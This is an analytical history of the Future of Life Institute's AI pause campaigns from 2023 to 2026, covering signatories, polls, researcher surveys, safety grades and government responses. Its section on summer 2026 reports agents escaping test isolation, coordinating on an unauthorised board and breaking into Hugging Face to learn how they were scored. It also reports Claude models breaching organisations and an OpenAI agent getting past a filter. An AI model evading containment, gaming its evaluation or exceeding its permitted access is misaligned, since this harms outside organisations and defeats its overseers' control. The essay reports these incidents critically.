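The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), known as the pause letter, asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every important company. If the companies could not arrange this quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. The laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, overseen by independent auditors, so that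 any system that followed the rules would be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

The open letter did not ask for a halt to AI research in general, and the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) stressed that companies could keep selling their existing systems.

Nobody explained how to tell whether a system was more powerful than GPT-4. FLI's FAQs referred to models "larger than GPT-4", which is a different test, because a small, well-trained model can outperform a larger one. OpenAI had also kept GPT-4's size secret, so its rivals could not have known whether their own models were larger. The signatories pointed out that society had already held back from human cloning and from some experiments that make viruses more dangerous, but in those cases scientists could specify which experiments they were giving up.

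FLI saw itself in the tradition of the atomic scientists. Its newsletter that month, *Pause Giant AI Experiments!* (Akhil, 2023), included an item on why the Franck Report and Szilard's petition were still relevant. Unlike Franck's committee, FLI had no single government to persuade.

Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio were among the first to sign. Bengio's institute, Mila, announced his signature in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. In 2015 he had worried that talk of extreme danger would put off students and investors. The letter passed 50,000 signatures within two months, but FLI's page later gave only 31,810, most likely because FLI removed names it couldn't confirm. In the first days, pranksters had signed for several people, including Yann LeCun, who had to announce that he hadn't signed and disagreed with the letter.

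### Why people signed

In *Why They're Worried* (2023), two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec, asked some of the early signatories about their motives. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories. They wrote the paper for a course, without peer review, and admitted that the sample was small and biased. They had emailed extra people at MIT, who were more likely to answer.

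Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause, and some didn't think it was the right step. A large majority did not expect an apocalypse. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the request and the reasons for it were both wrong, but signed because the famous names would get the public's attention. One anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter.

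They signed mainly to send a message, but to different audiences. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter would give cautious companies "some cover" for going more slowly. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, expected a thousand signatures to achieve nothing by themselves, but he hoped to reach regulators, who could make a difference. Others wanted ordinary people to pay attention.

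Most of them worried about convincing falsehoods, fraud, lost jobs, chatbots that people grow too attached to, and a few companies becoming as powerful as states. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, compared AI companies to a civil engineer who builds a new kind of bridge and lets the public try it out. Only a few shared FLI's fear of extinction. One, the programmer James Koppel, argued that people should not pursue powerful AI if it has even a 1% chance of wiping them out, the same threshold Aguirre had set in 2015.

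The signatures are therefore good evidence that many people who knew the field wanted it to slow down, but they don't reliably indicate how many of them feared superintelligence. AI researchers could sign FLI's 2015 letter because its requests were so modest. The 2023 letter was much more demanding, and many researchers signed it without agreeing to its demand.

### What companies and governments did next

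No leading laboratory paused. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when Fortune (2023) reported the letter on 29 March. In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed and that his company was not yet training GPT-5. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, a rival to GPT-4. In July Musk, who had signed the letter, launched xAI before the proposed six-month pause would have ended.

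The heads of the laboratories were more willing to sign the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which appeared at the end of May. It called for making the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed it. The statement was more frightening than anything in the pause letter, but it didn't require them to do anything.

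Governments moved faster than the signatories had expected. Huw Price noted in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that existential risk from AI was soon a subject at the White House, at 10 Downing Street and in the European Parliament. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. The next month 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in England. Neither measure stopped anyone from training a model, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

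It is hard to say how much of this FLI caused. ChatGPT had already made AI a political subject four months before the letter, and the European Union had been drafting its AI law since 2021. When Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, raised the danger of extinction in the European Parliament that September, she quoted the Center for AI Safety's sentence, not FLI's letter.

FLI has a much stronger claim to have got people discussing a pause, and pollsters soon asked about one. According to AI Impacts, which collects such polls, YouGov found that 58% of Americans strongly supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development and another 22% somewhat supported it. Rethink Priorities, a research group, found slightly less support and thought its more neutral wording might explain the difference. It also found that 72% of Americans worried little or not at all about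 AI in their daily lives. Evidently, many people who supported a pause had not thought much about it before a pollster asked.

### Did it draw attention from present harms?

The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the harm that language models do. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, objected to the letter in a reply published within days. They agreed with a few of its proposals, such as marking AI-generated media, but thought that fearmongering and hype overshadowed them. They argued that the real harms were already happening, as companies exploited workers, took other people's data, filled the internet with synthetic text and images, and concentrated power in a few hands. They wanted rules that would force companies to be open about their systems and accountable for the results.

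In June 2023 a *Nature* editorial also told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today.

The complaint is partly a claim about the public's worries, and that can be tested. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, another read five about present dangers such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that all the items would be written in the same way. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms and, in the later experiments, how likely and how serious those harms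 were.

People who had read about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They also became slightly more worried about present harms in the first study, by 0.18 points, and the third study found a smaller rise that could easily have been chance. If such stories distracted people from present harms, that worry should have fallen.

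One result did point towards distraction. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi were testing dozens of hypotheses, so some results would look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the result fell just short of statistical significance, with a p-value of 0.051 against a threshold of 0.05. The larger third study found no such drop. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

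So reading about extinction doesn't seem to make people care less about bias or lost jobs. But the participants read five short items and answered straight away, so the experiments can't show what years of such headlines would do. They also didn't measure how governments, newspapers and foundations divide their time and money, which was much of what concerned the critics. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented harms.

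*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues against the institutional version of the charge. Critics have argued, for example, that warnings about extinction raise investment in AI, which then draws attention away from present harms. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the warnings. Even if the warnings brought in money, critics would still have to show that the money made people neglect present harms. The paper takes more seriously the worry that technology executives who talk about the distant future while lobbying for self-regulation could crowd out rules on present harms.

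Nobody has measured whether this happened on a large scale. The pause letter is weak evidence for it, because two of the four dangers the letter listed were propaganda and lost jobs. Its signatories also asked for new regulators, labels on AI-generated media and liability for harm. Bender and her colleagues would have wanted much of that, though for different reasons.

### A prohibition with two conditions

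In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, with no time limit. The prohibition would stay in place until scientists widely agreed that the work would be safe and that people could control the result, and until there was "strong public buy-in".

The superintelligence statement avoided some of the pause letter's problems. Companies could keep building ordinary AI tools, and the proposal no longer depended on a comparison with one OpenAI product. But it did not say who would enforce the prohibition or decide that scientists had reached a consensus. Lifting the prohibition required both scientific consensus and public support, so even a provably safe superintelligence would have to wait until the public wanted it. Russell described the statement as a proposal to require adequate safety measures and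 "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", though the text itself uses the word "prohibition".

FLI also defined superintelligence in two ways. On the statement's website, it would "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". In the press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026, which FLI's website now dates five months after the launch), it only has to outperform all humans at "most" such tasks. A law based on the second definition would take effect much earlier.

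Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the launch on 22 October and named the Duke and Duchess of Sussex first. Bengio and Hinton also signed, as did Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who had been Obama's national security adviser. Other signatories included a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, an adviser to the Pope on AI and the actor Stephen Fry. According to the Center for AI Safety, no open letter on AI safety had ever had a broader group of signatories.

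Two of the Nobel laureates on the list were the physicists Frank Wilczek and John Mather. Mather had not campaigned about AI in 2015. The list also included Beatrice Fihn, who led the campaign against nuclear weapons that won the Peace Prize in 2017.

The number of signatures is again unclear. In the summer of 2026, the statement's website showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition, while FLI's list of open letters showed 134,015. Either number is large for a petition but a tiny fraction of the population whose buy-in would be needed.

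### What the poll asked

FLI released a poll with the statement to show that the public agreed. Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults by text message and through an online panel between 29 September and 5 October (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). FLI's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) highlights that 64% thought superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable or should never be developed, and that only 5% supported "the status quo of fast, unregulated development".

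The 64% includes some 30% who wanted nobody ever to develop superhuman AI, a stricter position than FLI's. The remaining 34% or so would accept it once someone had confirmed that people could control it, which is in line with the statement's first condition.

The 5% is more misleading. It covers only respondents who said that companies should develop the technology "as quickly as possible". About 11% must have chosen another option, development through normal business processes, since the pollsters counted 16% for the two combined. Normal business arguably describes the status quo better than a race does. A further 16% had mixed views. Yet Tegmark told the press that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which counts everyone who did not pick the fastest option as an opponent of racing. He could fairly have made the still striking claim that opponents outnumbered supporters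 by four to one.

The earlier parts of the poll may have made people's answers more cautious. Before giving their opinions, people read that many researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, and that critics warn of "extreme risks". The pollsters also presented the other side, telling people that supporters expect "enormous benefits" and asking them to rate a list of those benefits. But a person who has just been asked to consider human extinction is likely to answer more cautiously than one who hasn't.

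Some people also seem to have agreed with whatever the pollster proposed. FLI reported that 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and that about as many wanted AI regulated like medicines. Far lighter regulation, like that of ordinary software, was also among the three most popular approaches, but FLI left it out of its summary. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development and an even larger share supported heavy regulation, so some must have supported both.

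A second poll, the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), is even less useful as a test. FLI's pollsters asked 1,004 likely voters in February 2026 to choose between two visions. In the first, humans stay in charge, children are safe, privacy is strong and companies are accountable for harm. In the second, progress is fast and markets decide. Voters preferred the first by 80% to 10%, but anyone who wanted both fast progress and safe children could not say so. The poll's question about superintelligence was better because it asked about that issue alone. It found that 69% agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until there is scientific consensus and public support, and 9% disagreed.

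Polls by different organizations, asking different questions in different years, all found that most Americans want caution, but how much they care is less certain. In a March 2025 YouGov poll cited by FLI, only 37% were concerned that AI could end the human race, though that was twice the share who wanted superhuman AI under current conditions.

### What AI researchers think

Scientists were far from the consensus that the statement's first condition depends on. In the autumn of 2023 Katja Grace's group repeated its survey with 2,778 researchers, almost four times as many as the year before. The median estimate for an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was still 5%. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. They also gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every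 task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than the 2022 survey's estimate.

Researchers who see a serious danger don't necessarily want to stop. In March 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About three-quarters thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI, and 70% opposed halting research on AGI until someone finds a way to control it fully. Americans told FLI's pollsters nearly the opposite, though they were asked about developing superintelligence, a higher bar than AGI, rather than about research. Even so, FLI had more support from the public than from AI researchers, whose agreement it had made a condition.

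Opinion on when AGI might arrive has stayed divided. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert expected AGI in 2050, if it comes this century at all. The institute used a demanding definition of AGI, and it thinks recent test results suggest that these experts are underestimating progress.

### From scientists to churches and unions

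FLI's allies had begun to doubt that extinction was a good subject for a mass campaign. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning and policy groups, argued that warnings of extinction had not led to lasting public action because people avoid thinking about their own death, find it hard to picture exponential growth, and see nothing of their own lives in stories about superintelligence. They found that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They had an interest in finding a message that works, but the low level of everyday worry in 2023 fits their account.

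Two months later, in January 2026, a group met in New Orleans and drafted *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which follows this advice closely. It opposes a "race to replace" people as creators, carers and companions, then in most jobs. Its more than thirty principles cover child protection, addictive chatbots, monopolies, privacy, and criminal penalties for some executives. One of them is a prohibition on superintelligence, with the same two conditions. The declaration does not use the word "extinction".

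By late 2026, 908 individuals and 313 organisations had signed. They included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies and Progressive Democrats of America. The number of organisations overstates the coalition's influence, since it includes a travel website and a sports photography business, and several names appear twice. But unlike a list of AI professors, the unions and churches have members who vote.

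They signed for varied reasons, as people had in 2023. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, supported only "the spirit" of the principles and published its own statement about workers' rights. It also warned against accepting that AI is inevitable and stressed AI's limitations, a different concern from the fear that AI will soon outwit everyone. Vardi, who had disagreed with almost every line of the pause letter, signed again. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, also signed, though in 2023 she had criticised the attention given to far-off dangers. Mustafa Suleyman's signature was the most surprising. He co-founded DeepMind and went on to run Microsoft's AI division, which only a few months earlier had announced a team to build what he called humanist superintelligence.

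FLI also announced an advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, which would spend up to $8 million and was running in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina (Future of Life Institute, 2026). All five states were electing a senator in November 2026, which probably explains the choice. In March 2026 Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, told state agencies to work with FLI on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions. This is one of the clearest cases of a government acting with FLI, and it concerned teenagers and chatbots, which the physicists had hardly mentioned in 2014.

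The drawback of this change is that people who join a movement to protect children may have no opinion about losing control of AI, and a government could satisfy most of the declaration while companies kept building superintelligence. But the earlier appeals, which had a narrower focus, had not stopped the companies either.

### Grading the companies

FLI also tried to pressure companies by comparing them. For the July edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, from how they test for dangerous abilities to how they treat whistleblowers. The evidence came from published documents and a questionnaire, with a cutoff of 3 June.

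Anthropic ranked first in the 2026 AI Safety Index with a C+, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Musk's xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives Anthropic's score as 2.66 out of 4.3, barely above its 2.64 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) a year earlier. Google DeepMind improved more, from 1.76 to 2.01.

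All nine companies did worst on "existential safety", which covers their plans for controlling systems more capable than people. None got more than a D+, according to FLI's summary, and six failed. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their systems came close to certain danger levels. Some now made a pause depend on what their competitors were doing, as Franck's argument about arms races would predict.

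FLI calls the panel independent, and its members have established careers outside the institute. But Russell has worked with FLI since its first year, and he and three other reviewers, David Krueger, Sharon Li and Tegan Maharaj, signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration. FLI chooses the indicators and keeps the individual grades secret, so outsiders can't check how much the seven disagreed. *eWeek* pointed out that the scores are not certifications of how safely any particular model behaves. The finding about broken promises is easier to trust than the grades, because anyone can check it by comparing a company's old policy with its new one.

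The index has had some direct effect. For the December 2025 edition, five leading companies answered FLI's questionnaire for the first time and disclosed information they had not published before. It's hard to see why they would have done so without the index.

### The summer of 2026

An attack by AI agents caused the biggest change in how people received the warnings. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for much of the industry. A week later, OpenAI found that the agents were probably its own. It had been testing how well they could attack computers, and had meant to keep them isolated from each other and the outside world. METR (August 2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board.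 About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scoring them.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

Agents that break into a company to learn about their scorer fit Omohundro's argument well, since nobody had given them a survival instinct or a grudge. The incident is weaker evidence that people would lose control for good, the last step of the physicists' argument, because OpenAI contained the agents once it found out what they were doing, but critics could no longer say that the problem was as remote as overpopulation on Mars.

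OpenAI then did part of what the pause letter had asked for. In August it announced that it had stopped one kind of training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 20 September another OpenAI agent got past a filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, reported that the company was pausing all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. By the end of the month it had shelved the public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

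On 12 September Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed with the essay and promised to match that commitment, and Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026).

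FLI had asked for outside experts and coordination three years earlier, but that doesn't show that it caused any of this. OpenAI stopped training after its agents had escaped, and each stop followed an incident or a finding about a particular model. Amodei and Altman had both ignored the pause letter, and as recently as February 2026 Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Krueger's comment on the July index welcomed gestures by company heads towards a coordinated slowdown, so these had begun before the break-in at Hugging Face became public. It is plausible that FLI and its allies kept the idea of a pause in circulation, so that executives who wanted one in 2026 did not have to invent it, but nobody has shown that this changed a decision.

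These pauses also fell well short of what the letter called for. Each company decided for itself when to stop and when to start again, outsiders could verify little, and competitors were free to continue.

### The opponents

Mark Zuckerberg saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026), he cited Meta's decision to hold back a model, which suggested that firms could judge the danger for themselves. The index gives some reason to doubt that, since Meta was one of the four companies whose promises had weakened.

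LeCun had objected to the pause letter in 2023 because he thought governments should regulate products and leave research alone. If he is right that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, a prohibition on superintelligence would have little to prohibit for some time. But people who share his doubts can still support a pause, because they may want to slow down systems they consider unreliable. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of claims about AI progress, signed the letter, and in September 2026 he disputed that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was AGI, as the Spanish newspaper Expansión reported.

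President Trump mattered most, because he could have imposed a moratorium. In September he rejected guardrails on AI and wrote that the only one needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Axios' *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*. Bannon, who had once worked for Trump, signed FLI's statement but evidently did not persuade him. The usual argument for Trump's position is that if America held back, China would overtake it. This is a serious argument against a pause in one country, but FLI had always asked for one that included everybody.

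On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A few days before the accord, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force". The government had adopted a term that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had used in obscure papers, but it had no intention of prohibiting superintelligence.
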